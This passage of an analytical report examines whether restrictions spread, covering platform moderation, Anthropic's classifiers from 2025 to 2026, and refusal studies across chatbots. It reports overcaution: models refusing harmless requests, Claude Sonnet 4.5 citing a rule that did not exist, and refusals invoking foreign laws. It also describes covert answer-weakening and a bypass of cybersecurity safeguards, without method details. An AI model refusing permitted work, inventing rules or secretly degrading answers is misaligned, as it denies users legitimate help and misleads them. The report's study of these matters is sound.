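| Case | Clarity of definition | Outside pressure | Reusable machinery | Who bears the cost of errors | Were errors visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stayed narrow or shrank** | | | | | |
| Known child abuse images | High | To find more | Yes, and others reused it | People wrongly reported | Rarely |
| Facebook's nudity rule | High, but crude | For exceptions | Some | Users | Yes, in famous cases |
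| COVID-19 rules | A list, but facts changed | First to remove, later to restore | Some | Users | Partly |
| Meta's hate speech rule | Low | In both directions | Yes | Users and targets of abuse | Partly |
| **Expanded** | | | | | |
| Terrorism hash database | High at first, then lower | To add material | Yes | Users | Rarely |
| Cleanfeed | High for each category | From copyright holders | Yes | Site owners and customers | Partly, in court |
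| Craigslist personals | Law narrower than the closure | From Congress | Not needed | Users | Yes |

Reusable machinery appears in both halves of the table, and so do clear definitions, so neither predicts by itself whether a restriction will widen.

Users suffer much of the harm from errors in nearly every row, so that doesn't distinguish the cases either. Visible errors helped most when the people who noticed them had some power over the company. Everyone could see that Craigslist had closed its personals, but the users who lost them had little bargaining power. Facebook's critics in 2016, by contrast, included a head of government.

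With seven cases and five features, though, a pattern could easily appear by chance. Several entries are also matters of judgment, and knowing how a case turned out may affect that judgment.

### The rules that nobody lists

These cases are well known because something happened to them, so they aren't a representative sample of platform rules. Suppose platforms have 1,000 rules, of which 100 widen, 50 narrow and 850 stay the same. If journalists write about half of the rules that change and one in 100 of the rest, they will cover about 84 rules. Fifty of those, or about 60%, will have widened, compared with 10% of all rules, so a reader who relied on the news would think widening is six times as common as it is.

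The bias can also favor cases where rules stayed narrow or were withdrawn. Well-known reversals usually involve a famous complainant, and nobody hears about the ordinary users whose complaints failed. Companies can also widen a rule as quietly as Twitter dropped one. Farid's argument that PhotoDNA never led to political censorship concerns one system that child protection groups watched closely, so it isn't evidence of how often less prominent systems expand beyond their original purpose.

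A fairer test would follow every written rule in force on a given date, such as 1 January 2015, for ten years. Researchers would record whether each rule widened, narrowed, ended or stayed the same, without selecting for controversial changes. Archives of old policies make this possible for public rules, but not for internal instructions for moderators and classifiers.

Even that list would omit restrictions that never took effect. In 2021 Apple announced that it would check photographs for known images of child abuse as users uploaded them to iCloud. Privacy groups objected, in part because governments might later make Apple search for other things, and The New York Times reported a year later that Apple had delayed the plan indefinitely. Since Apple never switched the system on, it is hard to tell whether the objectors' warning prevented a slide into broader searches or needlessly deprived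 some abused children of a protection.

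## Anthropic's safety classifiers from May 2025 to December 2026

Anthropic has widened and narrowed its filters several times since May 2025 and has usually published its reasons. Its record is therefore good evidence for testing the sceptical, mechanism and overbreadth views, although most of the figures come from the company itself.

### A narrow filter, built early

Before May 2025, Anthropic relied largely on training its models to refuse dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 that month, it added weapons classifiers, which it had trained on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. The classifiers were meant to stop users from getting help through the whole process of making a weapon, beyond what they could do without a language model.

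Anthropic wrote at the time that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed this protection. It added the classifiers anyway so that it could develop and test them before a model needed them, and it said it might remove or adjust them if Opus 4 proved less dangerous than feared.

Anthropic kept the classifiers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a document on the model's tests and safeguards, lists them among the standard safeguards on all the company's recent frontier models. By then the precaution had a firmer basis, because Anthropic was treating its newest model as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a known chemical or biological weapon.

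### Four new subjects in one launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A small group of security partners got the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Fable 5 kept the old weapons classifiers and gained new ones for four subjects, each with its own reason:

- **Cybersecurity:** the model could make attacks much easier and cheaper.
- **Biology and chemistry:** Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough.
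- **Distillation**, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers: the copy might be released without safeguards.
- **Frontier AI development:** the model might speed up other developers whose systems are just as risky and less well protected.

The evidence for the biology filter included an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams is a small sample, but if the model can replace rare expertise, that is a good reason to worry about new kinds of weapon as well as known ones.

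Anthropic had accepted a broad filter in order to launch sooner, and it didn't claim that blocking harmless questions, such as one about mitochondria, was justified. The model itself rarely refused harmless prompts in Anthropic's tests of other sensitive subjects, which suggests that the classifiers caused most of the unnecessary refusals, not the model's training.

Anthropic reported at launch that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified fallbacks, so the share of sessions that the filters disrupted by mistake must be lower. But Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, noted that Anthropic was counting sessions, not requests. If each request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a classifier, a chat with five requests has about a 0.5% chance of a fallback, while an automated coding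 job with 200 requests has about an 18% chance. The average also doesn't reflect the experience of biologists, who could expect a fallback in most sessions about their work.

### The hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic originally treated frontier AI development differently from the other three subjects. Fable 5 would still answer a flagged request, but less well, and the user wouldn't know. The methods included changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from thezvi, preserves the original wording.

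*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the protests began within hours and came from both AI safety experts and researchers who already disliked the company's closed approach. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limits would hold back people using AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

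Anthropic apologised the next day and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, and developers who connected their own software would get a reason, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's spokesperson also warned that users "may experience more false positives" while the company refined its classifiers. One possible explanation is that people try again when they can see they have been blocked, so the filter has to cover more.

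The change has a drawback for users whom the classifier flags by mistake, because a fallback replaces the whole model, whereas the hidden version was supposed to weaken only one skill. It was probably still the right decision. If a company secretly weakens some answers, every user who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether it was deliberate, including the great majority whom the limits never affect.

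Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic didn't, and users still get no notice of the limits it later trained into Fable 5.2.

### A bypass and a wider filter

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reported that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the ban because it deprived defenders of a useful tool.

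The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company gave no figure for that increase.

Anthropic maintained that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. In its tests, several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of the flaws, but every other model Anthropic tested could do that too. If this is right, the wider filter prevented very little harm, because anyone it stopped could have used another model.

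### How a safety margin moves outward

Anthropic's defence depends on the safety margin, which is the set of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that its classifiers block along with the harmful and ambiguous ones. Anthropic treats a request to build a chain of exploits as plainly harmful, and a request to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous, since attackers and defenders both want to do that. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

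The margin works like a fence set well back from a cliff. Someone who climbs the fence has broken a rule but hasn't fallen off the cliff. If the park moves the fence back after every climb, it will eventually close the whole hillside, even though the cliff hasn't moved.

The same can happen with a classifier. Suppose that requests have a danger score from 0 to 100, and that only those above 80 could do serious harm. Because the classifier makes mistakes, the company leaves a margin and blocks everything above 60. Then someone gets an answer to a request at 65, which is too low to do serious harm. If the company or a regulator still treats this as a breach of the core rule, the company has to block requests at 65 reliably, so it adds another margin and starts blocking everything above 45. After a breach at 50, it would have to lower the threshold to 30.

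Each of these decisions responds to a real breach, and none requires anyone to believe that a request at 50 is dangerous. This is a version of Volokh's enforcement need slope, in which evasion leads to a stricter rule. The events of June look like one round of this process. Anthropic cited the bypass as its reason for the new classifier but denied that the bypass had revealed any new danger, and the burden of the change fell on people doing ordinary coding.

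The government may have had a better reason than this account suggests. Someone who bypasses the safeguards on a borderline request is closer to getting dangerous help, and one successful bypass is some evidence that there are others. How much this matters depends on whether the same technique also works on dangerous requests. Anthropic thinks that most techniques are narrow and that nobody had found a universal one for Fable 5. But Anthropic was not a neutral judge, because it wanted its product back on sale.

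Anthropic has started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate such bypasses. Ratings would depend on how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A bypass that reaches only the margin should score low on added ability, so a company could record it without widening the filter. This will help only if governments accept the ratings.

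### Three rounds of narrowing

Anthropic then narrowed its filters in August, September and November 2026:

| Date | Model and subject | Reported fall | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Fable 5, biology | About 85% | Biology fallbacks across its products, in testing |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, cybersecurity | About 60% | Interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool |
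| 9 November | Fable 5.2, all blocks | About 55% | Blocks in early testing in three products, compared with Fable 5.1 |

After the August change, users could generally ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. The model still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Anthropic acknowledged that it wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Harmful requests are hard to identify because good and bad projects can require the same steps. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom.

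As part of the September change, Anthropic narrowed what the rule itself prohibited. *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that users could now look for vulnerabilities in software, but not develop exploits for them. Two months earlier, the company had returned from the export controls with a filter that blocked a technique for getting Fable 5 to do such work, but the margin did not keep widening. Requests for penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and for scanning compiled programs for flaws still went to the Opus models.

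Anthropic also widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cybersecurity. Even so, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. This can happen if a classifier gets better at recognising harmless requests, so that fewer of them fall within even a wider margin. The number of blocks is therefore an unreliable measure of how cautious a company has become.

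Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, breaks down the November figure. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects account for nearly all the blocks, and x is cybersecurity's share of the blocks on Fable 5.1, then

60x + 40(1 − x) = 55, so x = 0.75.

About three quarters of the blocks were therefore for cybersecurity. By the autumn, the filters were probably blocking programmers more often than students, although most of the jokes were about the biology filter.

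Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research, penetration testing and exploit writing. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says these safeguards allow Anthropic to offer the model to everyone. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for the Mythos version through the company's verification programmes.

### What the fallback figures leave out

These reductions measure different things, so they can't be multiplied together. Anthropic described the 85% in August as a fall in biology fallbacks generally, and in September as a fall in fallbacks for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If 900 out of 1,000 biology fallbacks had been for these harmless requests, cutting those by 85% would leave 135, plus the other 100, so the total would fall by about 77%. If only 500 had been for such requests, the total would fall by about 43%. The two descriptions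 agree only if nearly all the fallbacks were for harmless elementary questions, which is possible, given how broad the filter was.

Anthropic measured September's 60% cut in interventions against Fable 5's previous safeguards, which seems to mean the stricter ones it had added in July. If the July classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 130, for example, a 60% cut would bring them down to 52. That is 48% below the launch level, so part of the September improvement would only be reversing the July increase.

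None of these figures measures how many harmful requests now get through. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 requests a day, 20 of them harmful, and a new version blocks 4,500. The company can truthfully report 55% fewer blocks whether those 4,500 include all 20 harmful requests or only five. Harmful requests are so rare that missing most of them would hardly change the total number of blocks.

Anthropic has other evidence about safety. It checked that the August classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions, and it describes Fable 5.2's safeguards as being as robust as Fable 5.1's. Before the June launch, outside testers in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass and found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Two outside organisations tested the Fable 5.1 safeguards, and Anthropic reported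 no evidence of a critical bypass.

These tests mostly show how hard the filters are to defeat on purpose. They don't give a miss rate for ordinary traffic. To measure that, someone would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same requests and have experts judge a sample of what each let through. The experts would also have to separate misses from requests that Anthropic has decided to allow. For example, the company has accepted that some of the people who now use Fable to find vulnerabilities will be attackers, because allowing this use also helps defenders.

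### Costs to users and testers

The over-blocking became a running joke. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* quotes an observer who quipped after the August change that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Users also reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. An interrupted task is more disruptive than an unanswered question because the user may have to find out what the model had finished and start again.

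Criticism also came from inside Anthropic. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the month before, praised Fable 5 but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was harsher about the hidden limits on AI research. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, however, describes the visible filters as frustrating but intellectually consistent. That distinction seems fair, because a user who sees a fallback can at least use another model or complain.

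We can't tell from complaints how common the problem was, because people mostly share the absurd refusals. Anthropic's large cut in fallbacks is better evidence that the original filters were too broad, because the company reported that its protection was still strong afterward.

The filters also confused people trying to measure the model. When Fable 5 came back in July, many users thought it had become less capable. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside benchmarking company found the cause in a day. The model was the same, but a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, so the scores combined the results of two models.

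Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Some of the gap could be chance, since Anthropic gives a standard error of about four points on a related test. But paddo notes that the tasks weren't about cybersecurity, so whatever part of the gap is real comes from false positives.

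Scoring rules can make comparisons between models misleading too. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Fable 5 got zero on a task whenever a safeguard intervened. When a safeguard interrupted Fable 5.1, an Opus model finished the task and could still earn points. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Fable 5 scored 17.1%, but some of that improvement may come from the change in scoring. Someone relying on these figures could overestimate how fast AI is improving.

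### Did the first filter lead to the later ones?

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic reused its earlier classifier work. The company called Fable 5's classifiers "an extension of this previous work with extra coverage", and it had built its first classifiers early partly to learn how. The filters for distillation and AI development fit this pattern best. Both protect Anthropic's business as well as the public, and its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. A company without classifiers might not have built a whole system to enforce that ban, but extending an existing system to another subject was probably much cheaper, as Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism would predict.

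The two large filters look more like responses to a more capable model than a result of existing classifiers being easy to extend. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams, so the extension took considerable effort. The company also had weapons classifiers for about a year without extending them to ordinary biology, and Opus 4.6, one of its earlier models, had no safeguards that blocked cybersecurity requests. If ease of extension had been the main cause, we would expect the filters to have spread sooner. They spread when Anthropic prepared to give the public a model whose abilities it considered much more dangerous.

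In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, only to selected partners, and planned a general release once it had strong enough safeguards. Without the early classifiers, it would probably have kept Fable 5 from the public too. The student who asked about mitochondria would then have asked Opus 4.8, the same model that answered flagged questions in June. On that comparison, the filters left the student almost no worse off and gave everyone else a better model. Competition might instead have pushed Anthropic to release Fable 5 with weaker safeguards, in which case the filters did leave the student worse off, but the company's conduct in April makes that less likely.

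The overbreadth view best explains the biology block. Anthropic wrote on the first day that it hoped to narrow the filter and did so 59 days later, though nobody could use the model for 19 of those days. The July classifier is the clearest case of a slippery slope, because an evasion led directly to a broader block. But it was a single step, and Anthropic has since reversed much of it.

The narrowing doesn't prove that there was no slope, because an early filter could still have made the broad block more likely. Like the platforms' reversals, it does limit the harm a slope could have done. But in December 2026, Fable still blocks far more than the weapons questions that Anthropic's classifiers covered in May 2025, though users blocked in Anthropic's apps usually get an answer from an Opus model.

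Releases of more capable models should help show which explanation is right. If filters are spreading because the machinery for them already exists, Anthropic would keep adding subjects even where it has found no new danger. If they are spreading because models are becoming more capable, new filters should follow new abilities and narrow as the classifiers improve. Fable 5.1 was better than Fable 5 at both biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic launched it without adding a fifth subject. That favours the capability explanation, but only three months had passed since Fable 5 launched.

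## Whether AI companies' refusal rules have widened since 2023

Anthropic's classifiers cover a few dangerous subjects at one company. If refusal rules tended to spread, we would expect chatbots from many companies to refuse more kinds of request each year. Written rules and model behaviour need separate checks, because a company can leave a vague rule unchanged while training its models to refuse less.

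### Broad rules from the beginning

The best-known chatbots of 2023 were very cautious. Meta's Llama 2 was known for refusing to help kill a Python process, and Anthropic's Claude 2 had a similar reputation. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily because they misunderstood the context.

The written rules were also broad. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) reviewed the policies of six chatbots as of 8 January 2024. All six had rules against hate speech and false information, but none specified exactly which groups the hate speech rule protected. Anthropic's policy named six characteristics, such as race and religion, but left the list open.

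Social media companies took years to adopt rules this broad. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama argue that AI companies took a restrictive approach "from the outset", probably because they had seen the public backlash against social media platforms. This supports the overbreadth view, since a company that starts by banning all hateful content has little room to widen the ban.

Even so, the widening of social media platforms' rules could still have led AI companies to start with broader rules of their own. In February 2024, three of five chatbots would write a Facebook post arguing that COVID-19 had not leaked from a Chinese laboratory, but refused to write one arguing that it had. Meta had stopped removing the related claim that the virus was man-made almost three years earlier. The refusals may have come from an old platform norm or from attitudes in the news articles the chatbots were trained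 on.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) collected the policies of eight AI companies in May and June 2025 and found them still vague. Only the French company Mistral AI listed exactly whom its hate speech rule protected, and its terms of service contained a looser version. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, banned content that was "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar", while Elon Musk's xAI had no hate speech rule at all. Anthropic named the same six protected characteristics as in 2024 and still left the list open, so that part of its rule had neither widened nor narrowed, although its models' behaviour changed a great deal over the same period.

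### Guidance against needless refusals

A usage policy mostly covers what customers may do. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, describes how the company wants its models to behave, so changes to it bear more directly on refusals. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed itself to "intellectual freedom" and wrote that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, provided the model isn't causing significant harm. OpenAI said a model should still refuse to give detailed instructions for a bomb, but it encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions.

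The "Stay in bounds" section of the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec was supposed to cover every reason OpenAI wants its models to refuse. A complete list makes a widening of the refusal rules easier to detect, because the company has to add an entry before it can properly introduce a new kind of refusal. The list offers less protection if an entry is vague enough to be stretched to cover new refusals. Models also don't follow the document perfectly, so they may refuse for reasons that aren't on the list.

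In August 2025 OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle risky requests. Under the older method, a model learned to judge the request and either comply or refuse. The newer method, "safe completions", trains it to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. For example, someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous together might get a list of products to keep apart, but no instructions for making toxic gas.

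Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues describe safe completions as an attempt to reduce outright refusals, and they probably help many people who would otherwise have got no answer. But they could also widen a restriction, because a model that can leave out part of an answer may start to do so for questions it used to answer in full. This would be hard to see, since the number of refusals would fall even as some users got less information than before.

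On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company also dropped much of its detailed style guidance and explained how a model should use earlier conversations to judge what a user wants. The reorganisation seems to have changed little about refusals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the absolute prohibitions were unchanged and the order of authority between OpenAI, developers and users was essentially the same.

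Mowshowitz noticed a shift in how OpenAI explains the purpose of its highest-level rules. The new text puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on exposing private information or "violating applicable laws". Physical harm is fairly definite, but laws differ between countries, and some laws forbid people to criticise their rulers. OpenAI may not have had such laws in mind, but a reviewer could later stretch the phrase to cover them, which is a reason to watch how the company applies it.

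OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Judgement may prevent some of the silly refusals that come from applying a rule too literally. But the more a company relies on judgement, the less outsiders can tell from the document what a model will refuse.

Other companies have published statements against overcaution. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants the model to have, warns against refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms. Google worked to reduce Gemini 2.5's refusals of harmless requests. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. These are the companies' own accounts, so they show the companies' aims more reliably than their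 results.

### Where rules became stricter

OpenAI's rules for teenagers, by contrast, became stricter. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company. The following month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even for creative writing, but should still help adults who wanted to write a story about a suicide. That December, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec.

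A rule for teenagers can also restrict adults, because OpenAI has to guess many users' ages and planned to apply the stricter rules when in doubt. If 100 of 1,000 users are teenagers, and an age predictor flags 95 of them along with 5% of the 900 adults, the teenage rules will apply to 45 adults, about a third of everyone flagged. The rules would then restrict more people than OpenAI intended, even though they were written only for teenagers.

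Restrictions on dangerous technical help have also grown. Even after three rounds of narrowing, Anthropic's filters cover more than they did in 2025.

Restrictions on political questions haven't moved in only one direction either. In December 2023, Google announced that it would limit which election questions its chatbot answered before the 2024 American presidential election. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama thought this might mean restrictions were increasing. Their worry was reasonable at the time, but their later results don't support it.

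### Repeating the test after a year and a half

In February 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama gave 28 prompts to five chatbots. All the prompts concerned lawful but controversial opinions, such as whether transgender women should compete in women's tournaments. Ten asked for the arguments that people make for a view, and 18 asked for a Facebook post defending one. Between 26 August and 10 September 2025, their team put 64 prompts of the same two kinds to eight models. Three companies took part in both rounds:

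| Company and models | Arguments given, 2024 → 2025 | Facebook posts written, 2024 → 2025 | All prompts, 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude 2 → Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% → 100% | 0% → 58% | 36% → 73% |
| Google: Gemini → Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% → 100% | 33% → 85% | 46% → 91% |
| OpenAI: GPT-3.5 → GPT-5 | 100% → 100% | 56% → 68% | 71% → 80% |

Almost all of the early caution concerned the Facebook posts. Claude 2 would explain all the disputed opinions but wouldn't write any posts defending them. By 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote more than half of the posts.

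The changes at Anthropic and Google are too large for chance to explain easily, but OpenAI's could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT wrote 10 of the 18 posts in 2024. Two more would have raised its rate to 67%, almost the same as GPT-5's.

The two rounds also differed in ways that could affect the results. The second added subjects, including the war in Ukraine and the status of Taiwan. The first used chatbots that were free to the public, while the second used the default models for paying customers and reached them through an API. The team tested 12 of the prompts on each model through both the API and an ordinary chat window, and refusal rates were similar. But the researchers sent each prompt only once, in English, and a model can answer the same question differently each time.

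In 2024, a chatbot from the Israeli company AI21 Labs gave the requested answer to 93% of the prompts, so users who disliked Claude 2's refusals had an alternative. In 2025, the models from xAI, Meta and Mistral AI answered between 95% and 100%, while Alibaba's Qwen3 answered only 53%. The researchers tested different companies' models in the two rounds, so any difference between the overall averages would partly reflect which companies they chose.

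Models with the same average can also refuse different things. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each answered 80% of the prompts in 2025. GPT-5 gave the arguments for every view it was asked about but often declined to write posts. DeepSeek was more willing to write posts but refused even to give the arguments on some subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs.

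Some of the early refusals may have gone beyond the companies' own rules. In 2024 ChatGPT refused eight of the 28 prompts, but OpenAI's automatic tool for detecting policy violations flagged only one of them. This suggests over-refusal, but the researchers ran the tool on the prompts, and a harmless-looking prompt can still ask for a post that would break the rules.

The researchers were lenient about what counted as an answer. When they asked the chatbot Pi for the arguments against letting transgender people compete in women's tournaments, they accepted a reply that had 55 words presenting the arguments and 92 arguing against them. The Future of Free Speech, the think tank behind both tests, reports that some of the 2025 models redirected users without openly refusing and that subtle changes of stance were common. Refusals have clearly fallen on these subjects, but the answers may still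 show some of the earlier caution.

### Protest flyers and foreign laws

A restriction in one country can also affect users in another. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) looks at whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish their critics. In March 2026 the Board's researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

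The researchers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place they picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. They asked for a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions, and two texts that joked about violence or justified it. They sent each request five times from an Australian internet address and collected 13,524 answers.

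Models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the permissive places, and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Rates for the other requests differed little between the two groups. Models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both, and refused 94% of the violent requests about permissive places and 92% of those about restrictive ones.

Several models were responsible for most of the difference in flyers and limericks:

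| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Some of these refusals cited rules that, as far as the Oversight Board could tell, did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four out of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, and one reply claimed that the restriction "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". Yet it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who saw only the refusal would reasonably believe that Anthropic had a policy covering all political figures.

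Other refusals cited foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a flyer against the King of Thailand on the ground that it couldn't violate laws against insulting the monarchy. Those laws don't apply to an Australian in Australia. The Board warns that models may extend such restrictions to countries where the criticism is legal, much as Citron feared that platforms would apply one government's demands worldwide.

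The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause. The possible causes it lists are biases in the training data, interactions between the methods companies use to shape a model's behaviour, deliberate restrictions, and combinations of these. A model's stated reason doesn't establish the cause, because models often give confident explanations that don't describe what produced the answer.

The American companies, at least, may not have chosen this pattern. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the requests about restrictive places, while its Gemini 3 Flash refused none. If Google had decided to respect laws against insulting rulers, we would expect both models to follow that decision. A simpler explanation is that a model is trained on many articles in which critics of the Thai king go to prison, and its safety training teaches it to avoid putting people in danger. It may then refuse to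 make the flyer even though no developer gave it an example about Thailand.

Taiwan's results also suggest that law isn't the whole explanation. Taiwan protects political speech well, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to treat subjects connected with China as sensitive, much as other models learned to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

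The flyer request has a weakness that makes some refusals look more reasonable. It began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned. A model accessed through an API normally can't see where the user is, so it could easily infer that someone would hand out the flyer in Bangkok and face arrest. The models' reasoning did include concern for users' safety. When they advised against protesting, they mentioned risk in 57% of cases involving restrictive governments, compared with 12% of cases involving permissive ones.

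The Board's worry about a demonstration in Brisbane against the Chinese government therefore needs a separate test, with requests that place the protest in Australia. If models refused these requests less often, concern about local danger would explain part of the gap. Even then, refusing seems a poor way to protect a protester, who can probably judge the risk better than the model. Providing the flyer with a warning would protect the user at least as well.

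The study's main limit for the slope argument is that it covers only one month, March 2026. Some models refused more about restrictive countries that month, but without an earlier measurement, the 34% could be higher or lower than the figure for 2023 models. If the figure has risen, refusals may have spread without any company deciding that they should, and nobody would find the change by comparing old and new versions of a policy.

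### Opposite directions by subject

The record since 2023 doesn't show that refusal rules have widened overall. Refusals on contested political opinions have fallen, and companies' guidance on ordinary requests has become less cautious. Rules have become stricter on self-harm for teenagers, and on biology and cybersecurity as models became more capable. There is the least evidence either way about refusals to criticize repressive governments, which were first measured carefully only months ago.

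This pattern makes sense if companies weigh the harm of a wrong refusal against the harm of a wrong answer. Refusing to write a Facebook post about tournament rules can embarrass a company, but bad advice to a suicidal teenager can contribute to a death. The pattern also makes sense if companies mainly try to avoid blame, since a lawsuit over a suicide is far more damaging than a complaint about a refused post. Under either explanation, a company has little reason to restrict one subject merely because it already restricts another.

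Political pressure may also move the rules, as it did on the platforms. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts the agency's speculative premise with the Oversight Board's measurements. If refusals on American politics fall further after such a statement, researchers will have trouble telling whether companies corrected a mistake or gave way to the government.

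A single refusal rate for each year would hide most of this, because a fall on politics could offset a rise on self-harm. Better evidence would require researchers to put the same prompts to every major model when it comes out. They would need to:

- report each subject separately, and include genuinely dangerous requests;
- send each prompt several times, in several languages, through both the public app and the direct connection;
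- count partial answers and changes of stance as well as refusals;
- keep some prompts private, so that developers can't train their models on them.

The prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench could be a starting point for a repeated test, but both sets are public. The Future of Free Speech comes closest to running such a test. It also published an update in April 2025, but it changed its prompts between the first and last rounds. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* calls for continuous assessment by independent experts. Such monitoring has already found companies making unannounced moderation choices on political topics, according to the briefing paper *LLM Civic Discourse Convening*.

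Anyone can still run Llama 2 because Meta let people download it, but companies eventually withdraw their closed models. Unless somebody saves a closed model's answers while it is available, later researchers won't be able to check whether its successor refuses more.

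## What keeps a restriction from spreading

A company has to decide whether to adopt a restriction before monitoring can show whether it spreads. Someone who likes a narrow restriction but fears a broad one can oppose the narrow one, or support it and try to keep it from spreading.

### When fear defeats a good rule

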